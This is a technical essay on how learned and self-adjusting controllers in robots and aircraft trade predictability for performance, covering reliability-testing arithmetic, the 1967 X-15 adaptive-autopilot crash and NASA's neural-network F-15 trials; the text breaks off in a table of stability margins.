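# Learned reactive control in robots and autonomous vehicles: performance gained and predictability lost

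## Reactive control, learning and the meanings of predictability

A controller turns a machine's measurements into commands, such as how far to open a throttle or how hard to drive the motor in a robotic knee. A reactive controller computes each command from current or very recent sensor readings, and repeats the calculation many times a second without first making a long plan. Autopilots, drones, walking robots and the lane-keeping functions of cars all contain one. Engineers have traditionally designed these controllers by hand, but some newer ones get their behaviour from training, and others adjust themselves while the machine is running. These newer controllers often outperform hand-designed ones. The usual objection is that they are less predictable, but "predictable" has several meanings, and a controller can be predictable in one sense and quite unpredictable in another.

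### A loop that runs many times a second

Cruise control in a car shows the basic arrangement. The driver sets a speed, a sensor measures the actual speed, and the controller compares the two and moves the throttle. The engine then changes the speed, the sensor measures it again, and so on round the loop. The simplest rule for the middle step is proportional feedback:

u = K (r − y)

Here r is the speed the driver wants, y is the measured speed, u is the extra throttle, and K is a fixed number called the gain. If K is 5 percent of throttle for each kilometre per hour and the car is 4 km/h too slow, the controller adds 20 percent. A long hill requires extra throttle all the way up, but this rule adds throttle only while there is an error, so the car settles a little below the set speed. A larger K shrinks that error. But because the engine responds with a delay, too large a K makes the speed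 swing above and below the target. An engineer with a decent model of the car can calculate all of this before anyone drives it.

*A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (Fabisch, Petzoldt and colleagues, 2019) uses the roboticist Ronald Arkin's distinction between deliberative and reactive control. In deliberative control, perception feeds a model of the world and the machine derives its actions from that model, usually slowly and with a variable delay. Reactive control links perception directly to action, with simple computation and in real time. A satellite navigation system that picks a road is deliberative, while cruise control is reactive, and many machines contain both kinds of control.

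In the mid-1980s most researchers thought a mobile robot should be entirely deliberative. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), the dominant view divided the control system into parts for sensing, planning and execution. The model for this was Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Rodney Brooks of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did not think Shakey proved much. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, he argued that the robot worked because its builders had arranged its surroundings so that it could meet only a few kinds of situation. He added that its supposedly simple actions were tight feedback loops that used no world model.

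### Robots that surprised without learning

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) presented his alternative, the subsumption architecture, which is built in layers from the bottom up. The lowest layer only avoids contact with objects. The next makes the robot wander, and the one above that sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Further layers, which were mostly still planned, would build maps and eventually reason about how objects behave. The engineer finishes and debugs the lowest layer and then never alters it. A higher layer can read a lower layer's data and inject its own to override that layer, which goes on running as before. Each layer consists of small programs that step through a fixed list of states and send each other messages. The programs share no memory, there is no central control within a layer, and messages quite often get lost.

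The resulting robots could do things that none of their parts could do alone. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes Herbert, which wandered through offices and took empty soda cans off people's desks. The modules that generated Herbert's behaviour did not communicate with one another internally. Once the vision system had lined the robot up with a can, the wheels stopped. The arm's programs detected this by monitoring the wheels and started to move the arm, without a signal from the vision system. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so if a person handed Herbert a can, the robot would take it and retract its arm. Squirt, a much smaller robot, ran on 1,300 bytes of code. One layer searched for darkness, and another drove towards the last noise after a few minutes of silence. Together, these layers made Squirt creep from one hiding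 place to the next, towards wherever people had been active.

Herbert and Squirt used hand-written rules and no neural network. Even so, Brooks conceded that there was no "a priori guarantee" that useful behaviour would emerge from the parts, and that the builder relied on expectation without hard proof. He wrote in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that the field had no analytic tools for predicting which conflicts and "unexpected interactions" would follow from combining behaviours. Fabisch and colleagues likewise note that unforeseen high-level behaviour often emerges in reactive architectures. These are general admissions, not reports of a particular mishap, but Brooks was the approach's chief advocate and had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

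Part of the difficulty lay outside the program. Jonathan Connell, who worked in the same laboratory, found that his robot's magnetic compass gave a different north in different parts of the building. The reading at any one spot was consistent over time, but Brooks points out that nobody could have known it without taking that compass, or a similar one, to the spot. So a designer can know every line of a reactive program and still not know what the machine will do, because its behaviour depends on the input it gets from its surroundings. Learning adds to this existing problem.

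### Commands by optimization and commands by training

Proportional feedback looks only at the present error. Model predictive control (MPC) looks a short way ahead. At every step the controller solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ, uₙ), where xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

The state x₀ includes the machine's current position and speed, as measured by its sensors. The function f is an explicit physical model that predicts the next state from the current state and a command u. The cost ℓ increases when the machine strays from its path or wastes energy. The controller searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost over the next n steps, subject to limits such as a motor's maximum force. It sends only the first command, u₀, to the motors and discards the rest, then measures the state and solves the problem again. If a gust has pushed the machine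 off the predicted path, the new solution starts from the machine's actual state.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the engineer writes down neither the rule nor, necessarily, a model for the controller to use in operation. The engineer writes a reward, which is a numerical score for each moment of behaviour, and a training program looks for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. A policy is a function from observations to commands, here usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers θ. Training aims to

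choose θ to maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over many runs. The training program tries varied commands and shifts θ towards those that led to higher totals. Most of this usually happens in simulation, since an untrained walking robot falls over constantly and a real one would soon break.

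A reward specifies what a robot should achieve but leaves open how. Fabisch and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that Petar Kormushev and others taught to flip a pancake. The arm started from a human demonstration, improved by trial and error, and first caught the pancake after 50 attempts. It learned to move the pan softly downward during the catch, which made the pancake less likely to bounce out, although the reward did not directly encode this movement. The unplanned movement helped here, but the same freedom can produce movements that nobody wants.

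Learned reactive policies are usually compared with MPC because both take the current state and return a command within milliseconds. Engineers can therefore swap one for the other on the same machine and compare, for instance, the lap times of a racing drone. A long-range planner would be a poor comparison because it works on a slower timescale. Simple proportional feedback is often too weak a baseline for a machine that has to balance or turn near the limit of its motors, where a good command depends on what the machine must do half a second later. MPC accounts for this by looking ahead during operation, whereas a learned policy has trained on a great many such situations and needs only a single pass through its network.

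MPC and trained networks also fail differently. MPC needs a model that is accurate yet simple enough to optimize in the time available. If the model leaves out something important, such as a slipping foot or the wash from a propeller, the controller optimizes for a machine that differs from the real one. But an engineer can read the model, the cost function and the limits, and can inspect the short trajectory the controller was trying to follow, whereas a trained network contains no such written account. When Fabisch and colleagues wrote their survey, some of the most impressive machines still relied on optimization. They note that people often assumed Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas used reinforcement learning, although the published work on Atlas described state estimation and optimization.

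### After training

Once training ends, engineers normally stop changing θ and copy it into the machine. The resulting frozen policy still responds to its surroundings, and if the network keeps a memory of recent readings, it may respond differently to the same reading on ice and on carpet. But the function from readings (and memory) to commands stays the same, so tests run last month were run on the same controller that is in use today.

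With online adaptation, the controller's parameters change during operation. For example, a cruise control could raise its own gain K when the car responds sluggishly, perhaps because it is pulling a trailer. Such a machine can cope with damage, wear or loads that its designers never measured, but its behaviour depends on everything that has happened to it since it left the factory. Two identical cars may have different gains after a month, and a bad sensor can cause a controller to adjust its parameters wrongly. Public discussion tends to use "learning" for both online adaptation and neural networks, although either can be used without the other.

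A frozen policy has to cope with variety some other way, usually through domain randomization. A simulator never matches the real machine exactly, and a policy trained in a single simulated world may come to depend on details that are false, so engineers train it across many. In one run the floor is slippery, in the next the robot is 10 percent heavier, and in another the motors respond late or the sensors are noisy. A policy that scores well across all of these has a better chance on the real machine, whose true friction and mass hopefully lie somewhere inside the range. But a policy prepared for ice as well as rubber may move more cautiously on rubber than it needs to, which reduces performance. The engineers also choose the ranges, and the training gives no assurance about conditions they did not think to vary.

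### Four senses of predictability

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the principle that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability must specify which respects and conditions it covers. It also helps to specify what "predictable" means, and four senses of the word matter here.

*Provable bounds* are the strictest kind of predictability. A controller has them if it has been proved that its behaviour stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. Brooks sketched how such a proof might go for a robot that follows a wall. The engineer describes the task as keeping three sonar readings within certain ranges, rather than as keeping a certain distance from the wall. The engineer then considers every arrangement of the world that could have produced a permitted set of readings,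 and shows that the robot's next action leads to another permitted set. If that holds at each step, the robot cannot lose the wall. However, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may differ from the real product in the real world.

*Statistical reliability* means that testers have measured a failure rate under stated conditions, which requires no understanding of the controller. An insurer can use a figure of one fall per thousand hours even if nobody knows why the robot falls, but the figure doesn't help predict whether the robot will fall on the next staircase.

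*Foreseeable action* means that a person in or near a machine can tell what it will do next. That person might be a pedestrian at a crossing, a pilot in the cockpit or a worker sharing an aisle with a robot. A frozen network without random elements gives the same command for the same input every time, but someone standing beside the machine may still be unable to tell which way it is about to step.

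Finally, predictability can mean *traceable cause*, the ability of engineers to find what produced a failure and correct it. In a hand-written controller, the cause may be a wrong sign or a gain set too high. With a trained network, engineers can usually replay the recorded inputs and reproduce the bad command exactly, but the command comes from many parameters acting together, and there may be no single one to repair. Retraining with the failure included may well fix it, but may also change the controller's behaviour elsewhere.

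The layered robots at MIT had traceable cause but lacked provable bounds. Brooks had no proof that Herbert's behaviours would combine well. When people in his audiences suggested that such systems must be almost impossible to debug, he replied that this had not been his experience, because anyone watching the robot in a real room could see at a glance how it was interacting with its surroundings. A system can also have provable bounds without traceable cause. Suppose an aircraft carries a neural network that can move the rudder by at most two degrees, because a few lines of ordinary code cut off anything larger. This cap, called an authority limit, provably bounds how much rudder the network can command, but the reason for any particular command remains obscure.

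### How much testing a failure rate needs

Of the four, statistical reliability looks the easiest to assess for a learned controller, since testers can run the network and count failures without examining how it works. This is practical for moderate reliability requirements, but the most demanding ones would take too many hours of testing.

Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in N hours is then e^(−λN). Testers who have seen no failures can ask how high λ could be before such a clean record became implausible, and the usual convention puts the line at a 5 percent chance:

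e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/N, or about 3/N

The upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence is therefore about 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. If a warehouse robot is allowed to fall once in a thousand hours, 3,000 failure-free hours are enough, and ten robots running day and night can log them in under two weeks. Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine about 340,000 years and a thousand machines more than three centuries. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

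Littlewood and Strigini cite one failure per billion hours as the most frequently quoted limit for catastrophic failure conditions in civil transport aircraft, although the rule as they describe it does not count software faults. They also show that this limit is less excessive than it sounds, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life, that rate gives a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

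Several assumptions stand behind the 3/N rule:

- The failure rate stays constant, and failures do not come in clusters.
- The test conditions match real use, in kind and in proportion.
- The testers recognize every failure that happens.
- Nobody changes the controller during the test or afterwards.
- If several machines share the hours, they are alike in every way that matters.

Online adaptation changes the controller during operation, so its failure rate may not stay constant. Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if the probability of failure varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in a mission, which takes even more testing than a system that stays the same would need. A frozen policy avoids this problem until someone retrains it. Strictly speaking, the count of hours without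 failure then restarts at zero, although few engineers would treat the earlier hours as worthless.

The 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center is one of the two standard sources on the limits of testing. Their example is ten times stricter than the one above, with a failure probability of one in a billion for a whole ten-hour mission. They calculate that testers should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a single failure with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000 units, and they add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

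Littlewood and Strigini, in the other source, reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run t₀ hours without failure will run another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is thus an even chance of another 1,000, and an even chance of another billion requires a billion hours already observed without failure. Only someone who starts with strong beliefs can draw stronger conclusions, and such beliefs need grounds. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to the next failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before testing begins.

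One way researchers have tried to get around this arithmetic is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command and control system through 130 failures and found diminishing returns, because the frequent faults surface early and the remaining ones are rare and slow to find. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times.

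Redundancy looks more promising, but its calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million and a majority vote decides, independence implies that two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more coincident errors than independence would allow. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence for very reliable systems, because joint failures might be a thousand times more frequent than the theory predicts and a century of testing would probably still show none. Two neural networks trained in the same simulator on the same reward also seem prone to coincident failures.

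Simulation can supply test hours much faster than real time, and it has improved greatly. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster and cheaper computers make very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the test setup is trustworthy and correctly distinguishes failure from success. This seems a serious worry for policies that also learned in simulation, because an error in the simulator's physics could distort the training and the test in the same way.

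Large fleets are the only way to collect billions of hours of driving. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would collect 3 billion hours in about eight years. But the public would already be bearing the risk while those hours accumulated, and the hours would count together only if the software stayed unchanged for all eight years, which doesn't happen with car software.

Measuring software reliability can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, those who drafted IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommend statistical testing at the most demanding safety level but recognize that demonstrating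 ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood and Strigini themselves object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit for all software. The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the failure rate it has to meet and the money available.

The required failure rate matters most for learned controllers. If a failure would tip over a warehouse robot, a few thousand hours of trials can show whether a trained network is good enough, even if nobody understands how it works. If a failure would mean the loss of an airliner, no practical amount of testing can show this for either a network or hand-written software. Engineers then have to rely on the other senses of predictability: a proof, a cause they can trace, or a limit on what the component may do, such as a simpler monitor that can take over from it.

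## The X-15's self-adjusting autopilot and the crash of 1967

Minneapolis-Honeywell developed the MH-96 autopilot around 1960 for aircraft that would fly to the edge of space. It was an early case of online adaptation, although it contained no neural network. Throughout a flight it changed its own gains, one each for pitch (nose up or down), roll, and yaw (nose left or right). Its designers had tested it in simulations and in flight but had no proof that it would stay stable. The MH-96 flew 65 times on the third of the three X-15 rocket planes. On the last of those flights, on 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up in the air and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, this was the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control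 system.

### From dense air to almost none

A B-52 bomber carried each X-15 to about 45,000 feet (14 km) and released it. The X-15's rocket burned for little more than a minute. The aircraft then coasted above most of the atmosphere, fell back and glided to a landing. An average flight lasted about 12 minutes.

The turning force that a tail surface produces at a given angle depends on the dynamic pressure:

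Q = ½ρV²

Here ρ is air density and V is speed. The *X-15 Flight Request* for Adams's last flight, written for a slightly earlier date, planned for a Q of 535 pounds per square foot 26 seconds after launch, 0.7 at the peak and 822 during the pull-out two minutes later. Other things being equal, the tail would be over a thousand times as effective in the pull-out as at the peak.

No single gain suits both conditions. A gain that steadies the aircraft in dense air has little effect in thin air, and one large enough for thin air overcorrects lower down. Engineers usually solve this by measuring airspeed and pressure and looking up the gain in a table, but this requires good measurements and accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft. The US Air Force wanted a system that needed neither. Near the top of the flight, the air was too thin for any gain to be high enough, so small rockets called reaction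 controls turned the aircraft instead.

### How the MH-96 found its gain

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the basic loop. The position of the pilot's stick set the requested rate of rotation. A simple circuit, called the model, converted this request into the smooth response the designers wanted, which in pitch completed about 63 percent of any change in the first half second. A gyroscope measured the actual rate, and the autopilot moved the tail in proportion to the difference between the model's rate and the actual one, as the cruise control does with the throttle.

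A high gain makes such a loop insensitive to changes in the aircraft. Let G be the gain multiplied by the aircraft's response to its tail. In the simplest case, the aircraft settles at G/(1 + G) of the requested rate, which is 95 percent when G is 20. If the tail then loses half its effectiveness, G falls to 10 and the aircraft still reaches 91 percent. Starting from a G of 1, the same loss would reduce the response from 50 percent to 33 percent. The designers therefore wanted as much gain as possible, up to the critical gain, at which the loop starts to oscillate.

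The critical gain changed all the time, and the MH-96 located it by running right next to it. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain the part that did this, the gain changer. A filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the loop would begin to oscillate. A rectifier converted what came through into a steady voltage, and the circuit compared this with a fixed reference. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the result as

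y = |F(δ)| − k

where δ is the controller's output, F is the filter and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. If y was positive, small motors turned the gain down, and if it was negative, they turned it up. During a climb the tail lost effectiveness, the oscillation faded and the gain rose. On the way down the oscillation grew and the gain fell. The tail trembled slightly, and the autopilot needed no measurement of the air.

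Since a high gain normally meant thin air, the designers also used the gain to arm and disarm the reaction controls. The MH-96 armed them when the average gain rose above 90 percent of its maximum and disarmed them to save fuel when the average fell below 60 percent.

### Sixty-five flights

NASA recorded the MH-96's largest benefit during re-entry. An X-15 usually met the atmosphere slightly misaligned and began to swing. The MH-96 had a high gain in thin air and damped most of this motion before the deceleration became severe. The fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s often did not. A pilot who tried to stop the swinging by hand could easily make it worse, because its frequency changed as the air thickened.

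The response was also nearly constant wherever there was enough air to steer with, even when the aircraft itself changed. Engineers once coated one side of the horizontal tail with half an inch of experimental heat-shield material, and the handling did not change. In a simulator, they altered the X-15's aerodynamics until a pilot could not fly it unaided, but its handling remained acceptable with the MH-96. The electronics had two channels, and if one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. Only two lasting failures affected performance during the programme, and the pilot noticed just one.

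In denser air, however, pilots rated the MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain system. Both damped unwanted motions quickly, and the pilots did not care that one did so more uniformly. They also missed some familiar cues. An ordinary aircraft drops its nose as it slows down, but the MH-96 held the nose in place, and Thompson and Welsh report that the aircraft felt completely solid until it lost control. Pilots lost this warning because the stick commanded a rate of rotation. A fixed-gain autopilot can work the same way, so the loss is not a drawback of adaptation itself.

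The high gain also caused other problems. On one flight, the older, low-gain system had made the horizontal tail vibrate at its natural frequency, and the MH-96 would have made it vibrate more strongly. Engineers added a notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies. But the filter delayed the remaining signals, which made the control loop more likely to oscillate, so the engineers settled on a weaker filter and a lower range of gains.

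The gain changer also sometimes set the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all contained some signal at the filter's frequency, so the gain often dropped below the critical value unnecessarily. Thompson and Welsh report that the system usually operated away from the critical gain, though this rarely mattered. Setting the gain too high was more dangerous. A large command could drive the electronics to their maximum output, which hid the small oscillation from the filter, and the gain changer then raised the gain beyond the critical value. On two flights the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same pair of tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all of their available movement.

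Before the last flight, the MH-96 had flown 64 times, about 13 hours in total, without the loss of an aircraft. By the 3/N rule, that record could not exclude a loss rate of about one in twenty flights.

### How a rate limit sustains an oscillation

The X-15's hydraulic actuators could move the tail surfaces at no more than 26 degrees per second. If the autopilot commanded a swing of 2 degrees either way every 1.5 seconds, the fastest part of the swing would require about 8 degrees per second, which the tail could follow. A swing of 20 degrees either way would require 84 degrees per second. The tail would then move at its maximum speed all the time and cover only 19.5 degrees in each half cycle of 0.75 seconds, or 9.75 degrees either side of the centre.

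It also runs late. When the command has peaked and starts to fall, the tail is still on its way up, and it turns round only when the falling command meets it. For a command of size A and period T, with a rate limit R well below what the command requires, the lag is

(T/2π) · arccos(RT/4A)

With the numbers above, RT/4A is 0.49 and the lag is a quarter of a second. Doubling the command to 40 degrees doesn't move the tail any further, but it lengthens the lag to 0.32 seconds.

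Feedback works by opposing a motion, but a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the aircraft the way it is already moving. Suppose the aircraft's inertia, the filters and the electronics already delay the correction by 0.5 seconds. The rate limit adds 0.25 seconds, bringing the delay to 0.75 seconds, half of the 1.5-second cycle, so each swing can drive the next.

Whether this happens depends on the gain. If the aircraft is pitching at up to 10 degrees per second, the autopilot commands up to 2 degrees of tail movement at a gain of 0.2, so the rate limit has no effect and the motion can die away. At a gain of 2, it commands up to 20 degrees, but the tail has time to move only 9.75 degrees to either side. The tail's movement then reinforces the oscillation, but its push has a fixed size, so the motion can settle where aerodynamic damping balances that push. Engineers call a self-sustaining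 oscillation like this a limit cycle. The tiny tremor that the gain changer looked for was also a limit cycle, but a harmless one.

These problems can occur without adaptation. The X-15 had an oscillation involving a rate-limited actuator on its first flight in 1959, two years before the MH-96 flew on the aircraft. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reports limit cycles with the ordinary stability system too, at high gain and high dynamic pressure. Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, describe the combined effect of limits on an actuator's speed and acceleration as largely unexplored.

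### Flight 3-65-97

Adams's flight was to reach about 250,000 feet (76 km) and carry several experiments, including a moving probe in a pod on the right wingtip. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the probe's motor began to arc sixty seconds after launch, at about 90,000 feet, and disturbed the whole electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had required the experimenters to test the probe under flight conditions, because it did not count as critical to the flight.

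After another 21 seconds, Adams reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments. He then switched his main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. During a planned wing-rocking maneuver, the aircraft banked further than intended, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. The disturbance also disconnected the pitch and roll dampers, which Adams re-engaged within about five seconds.

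Meanwhile the electrical noise was passing through the gain changer's filter, and the gain repeatedly fell. This would have made little difference in dense air, but on this flight the low gain disarmed the reaction controls for most of the aircraft's time above the atmosphere, and the pilot had no light or gauge to show this. According to Thompson and Welsh, the controls happened to have just rearmed each time Adams was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded.

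Adams apparently recognized a control problem shortly after the peak, at about 261,000 feet, and began firing the reaction controls by hand with a separate stick on his left. His inputs made sense for the display's usual mode but not for the one he had selected, and they turned the nose further from the direction of flight. Thompson and Welsh note that the automatic reaction controls would have resisted this turn if they had been working. Ground controllers told him his heading was good. The accident board later recommended a heading indicator for the control room, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*.

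The aircraft was flying sideways when it descended through 240,000 feet, and it entered a spin at about Mach 5. About ten seconds into the spin, a safety circuit disconnected the yaw damper's gyroscope. The circuit was meant to detect a broken gyroscope, and it reacted to any yaw faster than 20 degrees per second. Adams held his controls against the spin, and after three turns the aircraft came out of it in an inverted dive at about 120,000 feet.

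After the spin, the aircraft was under control for only a few seconds. During the spin, the large commands and fast rotation had masked the signals that normally reduced the gain, and all three gains had climbed to their maximum. They needed to fall as the air thickened, but the pitch gain stayed high. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail began swinging through a total of 20 degrees at its maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, or one cycle every 1.5 seconds, much as in the example above. This oscillation took up the tail's entire movement, so Adams had neither pitch nor roll control. It continued for 17 seconds, until the forces exceeded the structure's strength and the aircraft broke up at roughly 60,000 feet.

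### How far the adaptation was to blame

In 1970, Milton Thompson, a former X-15 pilot, and James Welsh blamed the loss partly on adaptation. They wrote that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final oscillation, but that the adaptive feature was supposed to work despite such practical compromises.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky emphasize the missing theory more. In *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Dydek (2007) writes that the disadvantage the crash exposed was the lack of guaranteed stability and performance. To reconstruct the crash, Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 and the MH-96 and modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and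 went into a rapidly rolling dive, with a limit cycle in the gain system.

They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller of their own. It combines gains calculated in advance for several flight conditions with an adaptive correction, which responds to the error between the aircraft and a stable reference model. If a tail surface has reached its maximum angle, part of that error comes from the limit itself, and no change of parameters can remove it. Their controller calculates this part and adapts only to the remainder:

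e_u = e − e_Δ

Here e is the total error and e_Δ is the part caused by the limit on the tail's angle. Separating the two lets them prove stability despite that limit. In simulation, their controller completed the flight with the same 80 percent loss.

The reconstruction shows that the MH-96 could have been unable to handle a sudden loss of control on one side, but it is weaker evidence of what actually happened. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript and believed that no recorded flight data were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of several signals. Those signals point to falling gains and disarmed reaction controls, both of which could occur without a tail surface losing most of its effect. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one did. The description of the simulated actuators includes a limit on angle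 but none on speed, although the speed limit affected the real oscillation.

For the same reasons, their claim that a modern controller would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely goes well beyond the evidence. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) still describe a design that handles limits on magnitude. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) gives a stability guarantee with hard limits on both magnitude and rate. Even that guarantee covers only the control loop and would not have helped Adams recognize which mode his display was in.

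In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) use reconstructed flight data to examine the chain of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures, and argue that these failures also shaped the pilot's decisions. In the companion analysis of human factors, Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the untested probe and to the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to warn Adams. They judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. But they also conclude that the MH-96 induced the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented it if he had disengaged the system when he took manual control.

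This account fits the recorded sequence better. It emphasizes people and procedures, but by its telling adaptation was still more to blame than that emphasis might suggest. The gain changer contributed to the crash through two opposite errors. Noise lowered the gain when the aircraft needed its reaction controls, and large signals later kept the gain high when it had to fall. A fixed gain would have prevented both errors, but not the arcing probe, the confusing display or the drift in heading. Both sides had some stake in the argument. Dydek and colleagues were promoting their own kind of controller, while Orr and VanZwieten had proposed a gain law for launch vehicles that resembled the X-15's and underlies the adaptive autopilot of NASA's Space Launch System.

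Thompson and Welsh doubted that adaptation was worth the added risk in the X-15, since the fixed-gain aircraft had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. They advised designers to choose an adaptive system only if it offered distinct advantages over a well-designed simpler one. The X-15 flew eight more times after the crash, without the MH-96.

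## NASA's neural-network F-15 and the adaptive autopilot of the Space Launch System

After the X-15 crash, NASA remained interested in autopilots that adjust themselves in flight. In the 2000s its pilots flew a single research F-15 with an experimental controller containing a neural network that kept learning in the air. In 2022 the Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's new Moon rocket, flew with a much simpler adaptive component as part of its standard flight software. The authority limit on the rocket's component does not by itself explain why it became standard while the F-15's network remained an experiment, because the F-15's network had limits too.

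### A network that corrected a controller

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) project aimed to let a pilot land after a major failure or combat damage, according to NASA's *F-15B #837 Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS)* (2003). The test aircraft had canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wings. Rhoades (2009), in *NASA #837 Tribute The Jet with a Thousand Faces*, dates the first version of the system to July 2002 and the second to January 2006.

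In the second version, which Bosworth describes in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, a reference model calculated how an aircraft with good handling would respond when the pilot moved the stick. The controller then used a simplified model of the F-15 to work backwards from this response to the control-surface positions that should produce it, a method called dynamic inversion. Ordinary feedback corrected the remaining error, but damage could make the F-15 model so inaccurate that the errors exceeded what feedback could correct.

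The network's job was to reduce these larger errors. In pitch, it added a correction to the acceleration that the controller was requesting:

correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₇b₇

The inputs b included the requested acceleration, the current error, the accumulated error and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The network learned the weights w. Its output was a plain weighted sum of the inputs, because the engineers had removed the more complicated terms to make the network faster to train and easier to analyse. Multiplying the error by a weight has the same effect as changing the gain of the ordinary feedback, so much of what the network did was adjust gains. It could also create new connections, such as one from the angle of attack to the tail.

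The software updated each weight 80 times a second:

rate of change of w = −G (e·b + L·|e|·w)

Here e is the feedback error, G sets the speed of learning, and L is a damping constant. The first term changes a weight as long as an error accompanies its input. The second pulls the weight back towards zero, but it too depends on the error. The engineers also kept the weights fixed whenever the error was below a threshold, which they set 20 percent above the errors they had seen in simulations of fairly aggressive flying without a failure. A weight that changed during an emergency would therefore keep its new value in the calm flight afterwards.

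### Simulated damage and weights that kept moving

Software simulated the failures. In one series of flights, it froze the left half of the horizontal tail, so that pulling the stick rolled the aircraft as well as raising its nose. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes tested this failure in formation flight and reported the results in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but they also found a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's late corrections add to the motion they are meant to stop. Bosworth's partial explanation, in a NASA presentation, is that the pilots unconsciously compensated for the asymmetry, so the network had to learn from stick movements that were themselves a response to the failure. The problem was not unique to this aircraft. *Flight Test Evaluation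 of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* mentions pilot-induced oscillations among the difficulties that NASA's flight tests of adaptive controllers had revealed.

A second simulated failure made the aircraft less stable. The canards normally turned with the angle of attack, and in flight the engineers changed the strength and direction of this response by multiplying it by −0.5 to −1.75 instead of the normal 1. The table gives Bosworth's measurements, with his gain margins converted from decibels to percentages. The first pair of columns gives the drop in feedback gain that would have made the aircraft unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a 360-degree cycle, that would have made it unstable.

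| Canard multiplier | Tolerable gain drop, no adaptation | Tolerable gain drop, with adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
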